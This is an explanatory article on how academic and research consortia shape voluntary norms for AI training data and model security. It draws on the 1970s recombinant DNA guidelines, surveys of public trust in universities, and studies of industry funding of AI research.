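# How academic and research consortia shape norms for AI safety and training data

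## What are research consortia, and how does a norm without legal force take hold?

A research consortium is a group of universities, research institutes or independent researchers, sometimes with companies or governments among them, that produces shared work or guidance. In artificial intelligence, these groups have released datasets, drafted recommendations on dangerous material and described how well companies should guard their models. Most of what they write has no legal force and amounts to a norm, which is a shared expectation about how developers or researchers should act. A document that sets out a norm, such as a set of principles, a code or a pledge, counts as soft law, meaning written rules that no court or regulator directly enforces.

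Many of these norms concern training data, the text, images, code or biological sequences from which an AI model learns. Curation is the work of choosing, filtering and licensing this material and recording what it contains. Other norms concern the trained model, which consists largely of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Other developers keep their weights secret and cannot reverse the loss if a copy is stolen. Model security means protecting weights from theft and keeping a model under test from reaching computer systems outside the test.

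### Who writes the norms

Groups that build datasets can build their views about data into what they release. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective, assembled a large body of text and released it for others to train on.

Others bring experts together to agree on a text, such as the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety. A later example is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report co-led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with academics, the British Standards Institution and a regional office of UNESCO. Being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement, since the writers state in a note that their conclusions do not represent the position of any individual,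 institution or country.

Governments run consortia too. In February 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits, according to The Observer's *Notre Dame joins consortium to develop safe artificial intelligence*. Sometimes a single institute publishes a report that others take up, as RAND, an American policy research organisation, did with its security levels for model weights.

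Companies also run consortia that look much the same from outside. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with over 50 members and collaborators, including nine US universities. Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* lists its stated objectives, which include benchmarks and evaluation standards for responsible development. The University of Notre Dame joined both the AI Alliance and the government's consortium, so membership lists are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of body. Who started a consortium, who funds it, and who can block a publication are more helpful distinctions. In a consortium run by companies, the firms a norm applies to also decide its wording.

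### How a voluntary norm gains force

None of these groups can fine a developer for ignoring its advice. A norm can still gain some force, usually because someone who controls something developers want makes compliance a condition of getting it.

In the simplest case, a norm spreads through reuse, without anyone being asked to follow it. A group releases a dataset from which it has already removed certain material. A developer short of time downloads it instead of building one, and the group's choices end up in the developer's model whether or not the developer agrees with them. Software tools spread norms similarly, since most people keep the default settings. But this only affects people who reuse the group's work. A company rich enough to collect its own data can ignore the group's choices, and a developer who dislikes a filter can put the removed material back.

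A licence adds an explicit condition. The publisher states what users may do, users accept the terms when they take the material, and a publisher who catches a breach can go to court under copyright or contract law. The difficulty lies in the catching. Biologists ran into it in the early 1970s, when Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to send certain hybrid viruses to other laboratories unless the recipients promised to take precautions. The NIH came round to requiring a signed memorandum. A number of the researchers failed to live up to it, as Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, records. (Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he writes about much of this history as a participant.)

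Conferences and journals influence scientists in a different way. Scientists want credit for being first, which Fredrickson calls the paramount personal reward of research, and editors help to assign it. If conference organisers ask every author where the training data came from, authors will expect the question and start keeping records months before they submit. Developers that publish nothing will not be asked.

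Funders can ask for compliance before the work begins and stop funding if they don't get it. Buyers have similar power over companies that take no grants. If a health ministry will consider only AI products whose makers document their training data, a supplier has a commercial reason to write the documentation. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the order and on whether anyone at the ministry reads the documentation.

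Officials can also copy a norm into a code of practice or a statute. Legislators rarely have the time or knowledge to write technical rules from scratch, so a finished text by recognised experts appeals to them. Once the norm is in a statute, it is no longer soft law, and a regulator can gain the power to inspect and punish. Even before then, people may follow a voluntary rule in the hope of avoiding a statute.

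### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

Several of these routes appear in a well-documented precedent from biology, the early research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often so that a bacterium will copy a foreign gene. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One plan was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg in June to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* work that autumn.

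Two years later the technique had become much easier. Scientists at a research meeting in New Hampshire in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Their letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures. The signers asked scientists throughout the world to hold off voluntarily on two sorts of experiment:

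- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, was determined that this not look like a private letter between scientists, so the group hastily became an official Academy committee before it published. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, replied with a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments he had already begun.

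The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people came, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg had the final say on the invitations. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until it ended. The participants' main idea was to match precautions to the estimated hazard of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as special laboratories. Others were biological, with researchers using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped.

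The organisers spent the last night writing a statement, then put it to a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The day after the vote, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

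The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes them as "guidelines, not regulations", with many more "shoulds" than "shalls". According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), a briefing for the US Congress, they bound only research that the NIH supported. But the NIH paid for most of the affected research, and other federal agencies soon agreed to require compliance from the scientists they funded. Most companies complied voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none reached the floor. Some states and towns passed their own ordinances.

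Goodwill alone may not have been enough to sustain the voluntary limits on recombinant DNA research. Berg and Singer (1995), who both helped organise Asilomar, claim in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the moratorium, but they offer no survey in support. Fredrickson writes that by the spring of 1976, after the conference, the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". He had a reason to stress the danger of delay, since he was defending his decision to issue the guidelines before the NIH had finished an environmental review. The two accounts are compatible, because the moratorium had to last seven months, while the agreements that replaced it had to last sixteen as competition in the field grew.

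Later events also suggest that the grant condition mattered. In 1981 David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, joined Allan Campbell in proposing to make the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. By then the NIH had greatly relaxed the rules, and that July it exempted work with the strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. But in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

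### The argument over the guest list

Asilomar drew criticism both during the conference and afterwards. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signers, who worked at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston University, did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, later faulted the choice of participants, the unclear decision-making and the treatment of dissent. He thought the organisers could have sought nominations from public health bodies and brought in environmental and workplace-safety groups.

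The agenda was also narrow. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the debates around Boston, points out that Asilomar focused on the conditions under which the research should proceed, not on whether it should. Commercial interests were present too, though the conference was ostensibly about hazards. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew about the effort.

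Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics and law out on purpose, because time was short, the applications that worried people were speculative, and the urgent question was whether the experiments could make anyone ill. This is a reasonable defence of the agenda but a weaker one of the guest list, because the meeting lacked the right experts even on illness. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, complained that hardly anyone there had experience of handling dangerous germs. Fredrickson came to agree that the drafters had lacked experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. As a result, the scientists themselves had to work under rules that were stricter than necessary, as the NIH had concluded by 1978.

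Researchers also had a less high-minded reason for keeping the discussion among colleagues. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later remark that they had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Krimsky himself conceded that a more open process risked losing control of the issues. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that scientific self-regulation on this model secured autonomy in the short run but bred distrust in the long run. The events of 1976 partly fit his view, since the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, began considering whether to write its own guidelines just as the NIH issued its guidelines.

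### What counts as evidence that a norm worked

When people say that a norm has had an effect, they may mean anything from a footnote to a sacrifice. It is worth separating four grades of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A developer cites the norm, in a paper, a policy or a speech.
2. A developer adopts it in writing, as its own commitment.
3. A developer carries it out, and someone can check that it did.
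4. A developer keeps to it when that is costly, for instance when a rival is about to get ahead.

Curtiss's 1974 memorandum was a fairly impressive written adoption of the norm, but a pledge to stop an experiment doesn't prove that the experiment stopped. The virologists who signed the NIH's memorandum and then ignored it had adopted its rules only on paper. Johnson reports that most companies had decided to comply with the guidelines, which is also evidence of adoption, but she cites no inspections. The race to clone the gene for human insulin, a product with obvious commercial value, tested whether researchers would follow the rules under pressure. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them during that race, which Yi takes as a sign that regulation of the technology was not very effective. This one breach can't show how many other laboratories complied under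 the same pressure, since compliance tends to leave less of a record than a scandal does.

Even the strongest grade does not establish that the norm caused the behavior. An inspection of laboratories in autumn 1974 would have found Berg's complying with the moratorium, since nobody there was putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. But Berg had shelved that experiment in 1971 after Pollack's telephone call, and the delay became indefinite when a co-worker left for Michigan in 1972, so the 1974 letter was not the reason his laboratory complied.

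Sometimes a norm follows the practice. At Asilomar, the working group on animal viruses first proposed that most experiments go ahead under existing National Cancer Institute guidelines, so a laboratory already following them could have complied without changing anything. Similarly, company staff who help draft an AI norm may describe what their employer already does. An outside event, such as a public scandal or a proposed law, may instead push both drafters and developers in the same direction at about the same time.

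For these reasons, a developer acting soon after a consortium published is weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a record of the decision itself, a policy that reproduces an unusual feature of the consortium's text, or a comparison with similar developers the norm did not reach. France in 1974 comes close to this standard. The government responded to Berg's published letter by setting up two committees, and that summer its research funding agency used grant reviews to impose a moratorium similar to the one the Americans had proposed.

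## Why might universities and research institutes be trusted to write AI norms?

When funders make a norm a condition of a grant, or legislators copy one into a bill, they have usually decided that the people who wrote it know the subject and are not merely serving their own interests. People assume this of academics more often than of companies. Several surveys suggest that the public trusts universities with AI more than it trusts most other bodies. Evidence that universities deserve this trust is harder to find, and the case for them rests mostly on arguments about how academic work is organised.

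### What the surveys found

The largest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents rated their confidence in five kinds of organization "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" on a five-point scale, which the researchers condensed into high, moderate and low. The table gives the results as percentages.

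| Body | Advanced economies (high / moderate / low) | Emerging economies (high / moderate / low) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50 / 35 / 15 | 58 / 30 / 12 |
| Healthcare institutions | 41 / 37 / 22 | 47 / 33 / 20 |
| Big technology companies | 30 / 34 / 36 | 55 / 29 / 16 |
| Government | 26 / 32 / 42 | 39 / 26 / 35 |
| Commercial organisations | 23 / 37 / 40 | 39 / 36 / 25 |

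Universities ranked first for confidence in both advanced and emerging economies. Counting only high confidence, they led big technology companies by 20 percentage points in advanced economies and by 3 points in emerging ones. More than 90% of respondents in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in the technology companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand. An academic body that presents itself as the independent alternative to industry therefore addresses a concern that is much more common in New Zealand than in Nigeria.

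Gillespie and colleagues call confidence in universities high, but their figures of 78% to 88% for universities and healthcare bodies count moderate answers as favourable. If only stronger answers count, the figure for universities in advanced economies is 50%. Even that may be slightly too high if graduates think better of universities than other people do. The team matched its samples to national populations on gender, age and region but not on education, and 51% of respondents had been to university.

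*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. Each person rated five institutions drawn at random from a list of 15, so roughly 670 people rated each one. Half of those asked about university researchers had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them to develop AI in the best interests of the public, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies. The universities' score should be read cautiously, because few people would conclude from the military's similar score that the military should write the rules for training data.

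Zhang and Dafoe also asked who could be trusted to *manage* AI, but did not include university researchers among the options. They did include non-governmental scientific organisations and the Partnership on AI, which they described to respondents as an association of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. This is the closest any of these surveys came to asking about a research consortium. Both options did relatively well, though about one respondent in five had no opinion of them. Technology companies got 41% and the federal government 26%, and no body on the list was trusted by a majority.

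In a survey published in 2021, 524 machine-learning researchers expressed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries. Their views were similar to the public's on scientists but sharply different on the military. The researchers' trust in scientific organisations is not very surprising, given their profession.

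More recent American figures are less favourable to universities. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), slightly more people said that schools and universities could not be trusted to use AI responsibly than said that they could, giving a net score of −3. AI companies (−14), large technology companies (−18) and the federal government (−28) scored lower. The question covered schools as well as universities and was about using AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of teachers who mark essays with a chatbot.

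Republicans, Democrats and independents differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although they think AI is about equally risky for society, according to *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. The paper gives no percentages for the difference in trust. By February 2026, Democrats had also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). If trust in universities also depends partly on party, some legislators may be unreceptive to a norm because it comes from a university.

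None of these surveys covered who should write guidance for AI developers. The Melbourne team did ask who should regulate AI, and 76% of respondents wanted international law and regulation, 69% their government or existing regulators, and 64% a dedicated, independent regulator. Universities were not an option there, or in a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, which Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. When RAND's respondents were asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, they most often picked "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people distrusted every choice. Among those who chose, more than half wanted either a public-private or a multinational partnership. That is mildly encouraging for consortia,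 which are a kind of partnership, but recommending how others should run powerful AI systems is a very different job from running one.

It also matters who ran the surveys. University of Melbourne researchers conducted the largest one, which included questions about universities, with funding from KPMG, a firm that advises companies on AI. The researchers state that they worked independently, and Morning Consult, a commercial pollster with no university to defend, also found that universities ranked above technology companies and the government. KPMG's interests, or at least a businesslike way of thinking, may be more apparent in the Melbourne report's conclusion that the results present an opportunity for technology firms and governments to collaborate with universities. A company that does so can benefit from the university's reputation.

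Researchers face a further difficulty when they measure trust in researchers. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes that marginalised groups whom researchers have exploited in the past may react very differently to survey methods. People with the best reasons to distrust universities may be among the least likely to fill in a university's questionnaire.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

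The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued, including in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that trust benefits people only when they place it in those who are trustworthy, so it is not worth increasing for its own sake. The victims of a fraudster, for instance, would have been better off trusting less. She looks for competence, honesty and reliability, and asks what the person is being trusted to do. In one of her examples, someone might trust a primary school teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

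Surveys measure trust rather crudely. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that their questions covered only whether a body would act in the public interest, and they suggest that later studies ask about competence, transparency and honesty. They also cite genetically modified food as a subject where general trust in scientists did not carry over. Scientists were among the most trusted groups in the United States, yet only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood the food's health effects very well. The public also believed that scientists cared more about their industry than about ordinary people. People could easily suspect AI researchers of the same, many of whom take money from AI companies or rely on those companies' computers.

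A much older account explains why someone might trust scientists without supposing that they are unusually good people. In a 1942 essay the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science:

- universalism: scientists judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the nationality, race or religion of the person who makes it;
- communism, which later writers often call communalism: findings belong to everyone, and a discoverer earns credit but no right to keep the discovery secret;
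- disinterestedness: scientists answer to other scientists, who can check their results, so cheating for personal gain rarely pays;
- organised scepticism: scientists hold off judgement until the evidence is in, and they examine claims that a church or a government might prefer them to leave alone.

Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to rivals testing one another's results, not to scientists being more honest by temperament than other people. He thought this protection weakens when experts address laypeople, who cannot check what they hear. Other experts then have less control over the speakers, who are more tempted to abuse their authority.

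Writing norms for AI falls largely into this gap. Other laboratories cannot replicate a recommendation that developers should license their training data the way they can replicate an experiment. The most important readers of such recommendations are also officials and managers, not rival scientists. So even if Merton was right about science, his account only partly supports trusting scientists who give advice.

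### Reasons for trust, and how far they go

The obvious reason to listen to academics is their expertise. People who train models can notice a risk early and judge whether a proposed fix is practical. For example, a lawyer might draft a rule requiring developers to remove one person's data from a finished model on request. A machine-learning researcher would point out that the only known dependable way to do this is to retrain the model without that data.

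This kind of knowledge is narrow, however. Norms on training data involve copyright, privacy and the livelihoods of writers and artists, and knowing how to train a model gives no special insight into these subjects. The molecular biologists at Asilomar had a similar gap in their knowledge of infection. The public seems to want a mixture of science and values, as respondents to the survey by Eom and colleagues thought that 57% of future public debate about AI policy should focus on science and 42% on the public's values. This supports wider panels that still include academics.

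Universities also have no flagship model to sell, so they don't lose sales when a rule makes training more expensive. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that AI experts at colleges and universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Academic jobs may leave people free to criticise, or critics of the industry may choose academic jobs. Either way, a panel made up only of company staff would probably hear less criticism. But universities have commercial interests too. They set up companies, compete for sponsors and apply for patents, as Stanford did on gene cloning.

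Academics are used to publishing their reasoning and letting others criticize it. If a research group recommends a filter for training data and releases both the filter and its test results, critics can run the filter themselves and show if it fails. They have much less to test in a company's internal policy. However, many norm-setting documents are not research papers. A committee can draft a consensus statement in private and publish it without data or peer review.

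O'Neill is also wary of openness for its own sake. Publishing more material does little for readers who can't judge it, and she thinks people and institutions should offer evidence that others can assess. For a dataset, that might mean a searchable sample and a plain account of what the curators removed, which would help a journalist or a musician more than a vast download.

Merton treated secrecy as the opposite of good scientific conduct, but researchers who write about dangerous biological data or the theft of model weights can have sound security reasons to withhold details. Readers could easily check a paper that explained exactly how to break into a developer's network, but publishing it would be irresponsible. So readers may have to take more of the argument on trust when the subject is one where mistakes would do the most harm.

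Job security is a weaker reason for trust than it looks. Tenured professors, whom a university can dismiss only for serious cause, can criticise a powerful company without fear of losing their jobs. But doctoral students and staff on short contracts do a good deal of AI research, and they may be looking for a job at one of the companies within a year or two. Independent research institutes generally do not offer tenure. Even for professors who have it, tenure protects their salary but not their laboratory's grant or its access to computers.

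Researchers also work across borders more easily than regulators do. A scientist in Beijing and one in Cambridge can co-write a report without an agreement between their governments, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh did for the World Internet Conference. Cross-border work matters because a rule that holds in only one country may just put that country's developers at a disadvantage. Some Americans apparently see the appeal of international arrangements. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, people who gave more importance to monitoring advanced AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership to manage it, even after the researchers controlled for views on American leadership and on China.

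The evidence for trust in foreign academics is thin, though. Gillespie and colleagues asked people about universities in their own country, so a high score in India doesn't measure what Indians think of Oxford. Trust in governments also varies by region. Southeast Asian countries trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North America and Europe are more sceptical, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. An international membership list also doesn't show whether the members could speak freely. An academic whose government punishes dissent may be unable to sign a text the government dislikes, or to refuse one it wants.

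### Objections to academic authority

Paul Berg could have carried out the experiment that worried him, but most academics who write about frontier AI could not train a frontier model themselves. Only a few companies can afford to, and they rarely let outsiders inspect the weights, training data or security arrangements. Academics have to work from published documents, open-weight models and whatever company staff are willing to say. On this view, academics who write norms for frontier developers are giving advice about work they have never done.

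This objection seems much stronger for model security than for training data. Checking whether a dataset's documentation records the terms on which its creators obtained each source requires the documentation, and perhaps a sample of the data, but no frontier model. Academics have also built datasets of their own, so they know how much time and money good records take. Judging whether a company could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its model's weights requires knowledge of the company's network and of how intelligence services operate, and few professors have either. It is sensible for them to invite company engineers and former officials to help, but some of those people will have an interest in the answer.

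Another complaint is that nobody elected academics to represent the public, and their opinions are not typical of it. The *AI Index Report* finds wide gaps between AI experts and the general public over how AI will affect employment, the economy and healthcare. Most people in these surveys also want their governments to act, which is different from wanting academics to write norms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), part of the University of Pennsylvania, polled 1,330 American adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

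Academics can reply that a voluntary norm takes no power away from voters, because legislators remain free to ignore it or pass something different. Until legislators decide, developers will follow their own rules if nobody else has written any, and those rules have no better democratic credentials. This is a good reply as long as the norm stays voluntary, but it gets weaker once a funder or regulator adopts the text. By then the academics have already settled questions of value, such as how much a writer's wish to stay out of a dataset should count against the usefulness of the data, and a legislature short of time may never reopen them.

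Bringing the public in earlier would help, but it is difficult. Zhang and Dafoe describe an AI ethics board set up by Google that included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google employees and civil society groups protested at their inclusion, and the board dissolved. People who disagree about politics will often disagree about who may sit on such a panel. A consortium that invites only academics avoids this dispute, but its members may then wrongly assume that everyone shares the views they agree on.

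Finally, academics have careers and causes of their own. A widely adopted norm brings its authors citations, invitations and perhaps a seat on a government committee, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem it addresses. Some held strong convictions about AI long before anyone asked them to draft norms. Ian Mitroff, an American social scientist, found similar commitment when he interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. He reported in 1974 that those seen by colleagues as most attached to their own hypotheses were also among the most highly rated. This differs from Merton's picture of detached inquiry, and Mitroff thought such commitment could be useful to science.

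Strong convictions need not ruin a panel if its members hold different ones and can publish a dissent. The greater risk is that people with one view of AI are overrepresented. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that "a few powerful voices" control public debate about AI. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether the rest of the field agreed with those voices. Karanam, a member of the same team at University College London, gives one conclusion in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. If that is right, a consortium that recruits researchers alarmed about human extinction will write norms that many of their colleagues would not have written.

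The colleagues may still be wrong. Most AI researchers do not study catastrophic risk, so polling them is a poor way to measure it. The answers are also getting old, since the team surveyed researchers in summer 2024, according to the record of its first report, University College London's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). But the survey gives readers of a consensus statement a reason to check how the organisers chose the signatories before treating it as the opinion of a whole field.

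## How does industry money reach AI researchers, and does it change their research?

Merton credited checking by rivals with keeping scientists honest, but that checking is weaker if the rivals depend on the same companies. Many AI researchers have an industry tie, meaning that a company funds or employs them, its staff write papers with them, or it gives them access to its data or computers. A tie can create a conflict of interest, which is an interest that tends to make someone's professional judgement less reliable. The conflict exists even if the interest doesn't sway the person.

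### How companies support researchers

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) traced many of these ties in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. Companies support academics in several ways:

- Grants and awards pay for a professor's research. Some combine company and government money, as when Amazon and the US National Science Foundation sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.
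- Fellowships pay for the time of a doctoral student or a young researcher.
- Joint appointments let one person work for a company and an academic institution at once. The Vector Institute in Toronto has had a Google vice president and the heads of Uber's and Nvidia's AI branches among its faculty.
- Employment includes internships and consulting during an academic career, as well as a permanent job later.
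- Computing credits let researchers run experiments on a company's machines for little or nothing.
- Access arrangements let chosen researchers study data or models that the company keeps from the public.

Companies also pay for the conferences where researchers present their work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks.

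Future employment is the hardest of these ties to measure, because a doctoral student who hopes to join a company has nothing to declare on a disclosure form.

### Why access can bind as tightly as money

Researchers who are refused a grant can apply to another funder, but if they want to know what went into a company's training data, they can only ask that company. They also need access for as long as their research lasts, so the company keeps leverage over them that it doesn't have once it has paid out a grant.

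AI researchers have become more dependent in this way as models have grown. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. They say universities find it increasingly hard to examine or challenge the resulting models. An academic can pay to query a closed model, but if the company later withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the experiment.

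Social media researchers have had this problem for longer. In the mid-2010s most platforms let academics download large amounts of data, but they later restricted access, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Others joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, and waited almost two years for the data. After they had written several papers, the dataset turned out to lack nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

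Access usually also comes with conditions. Platforms typically require researchers to delete any post that the company has removed, which protects users' privacy but leads researchers to underestimate how much harmful material there was. Researchers who fear losing their access may also hesitate to publish a study based on data they collected without permission.

Open-weight models make AI researchers less dependent on developers, because nobody needs permission to test them. But running a large model takes expensive hardware, and the weights alone don't reveal what the developer trained it on. Academics who study training data still depend on what the developer chooses to release.

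### How common are the ties?

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Over the five years to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The rest acknowledged no funding.

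These figures are probably too low. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and they may not mention free computing or data. If a company's own staff write a paper and acknowledge no grant, the paper presumably counts as unfunded. The publications database also lacked NeurIPS, so the team substituted another conference. The fall after 2020 may mean only that companies were publishing elsewhere, as Meta and OpenAI did with their technical reports on LLaMA and GPT-4. The series ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it misses the surge of investment that followed.

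Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Part of the gap may come from companies releasing software and datasets that other researchers then have to cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

Gnewuch and Ruas's other comparisons are less convincing. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of those with public or non-profit funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (A group's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each.) The threshold for high impact therefore differed between the groups, at 570 citations for industry-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations,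 which they interpret as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

The team describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it mostly cites other industry-funded research. Industry-funded papers cited each other at a rate about 2 percentage points above the average for all funding types. Publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind by more than that. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work than publicly funded papers did, by about seven weeks on average.

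In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined researchers' employers rather than their funders. They used software to classify the author affiliations on 58,687 papers as company or non-company. The papers were on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and 27.65% of them had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was higher at prestigious conferences than at small workshops (35% at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, compared with 18% at workshops).

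For 2022, one team found 9% and the other 36%. Both could be right, because Gnewuch and Ruas counted papers with company funding, while Bosten and Kleinberg counted papers with a company author. A paper that a professor writes alone on a Google grant would appear only in the first count, and one that a Google engineer writes with a student, without any grant, would appear only in the second. Bosten and Kleinberg call every paper with a company author a conflict of interest, which is a strict use of the term. About a tenth of those papers had no academic authors, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for independent research.

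Neither team tested whether the ties changed anyone's findings. The evidence on that is better in medicine and nutrition, where researchers can compare the results of many studies on similar questions. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2007 analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those without industry funding.

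### How a literature can lean without misconduct

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that companies rarely need to pay someone to change a result. Besides restricting access, companies can influence what scientists know by choosing which findings to publish, how to design studies, and whom to fund.

If a company runs many internal studies and publishes only the flattering ones, the published set can mislead even if each study is accurate. In one published study, Facebook employees found a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts at once. Hate speech had been falling on all platforms at about that time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and they doubt that the company succeeded on its first attempt.

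Study design leaves more room for disagreement. Researchers often report a *p* value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large by chance if there is no real effect. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted any value below 0.1. Their later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a *p* value of 0.015. After correcting for the many outcomes they had tested, the team raised this to 0.076 and treated the result as not significant. Both values would have met the earlier study's threshold. The contrast shows how much the threshold matters, but it doesn't show that anyone chose it to protect Meta. The correction is good practice, and different teams ran the two studies more than ten years apart.

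More troublingly, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election research's study period, and editors and reviewers did not know about them when they assessed the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone is measuring the pollution. However, their article is an argument, and they picked examples to support it, many of them about Meta.

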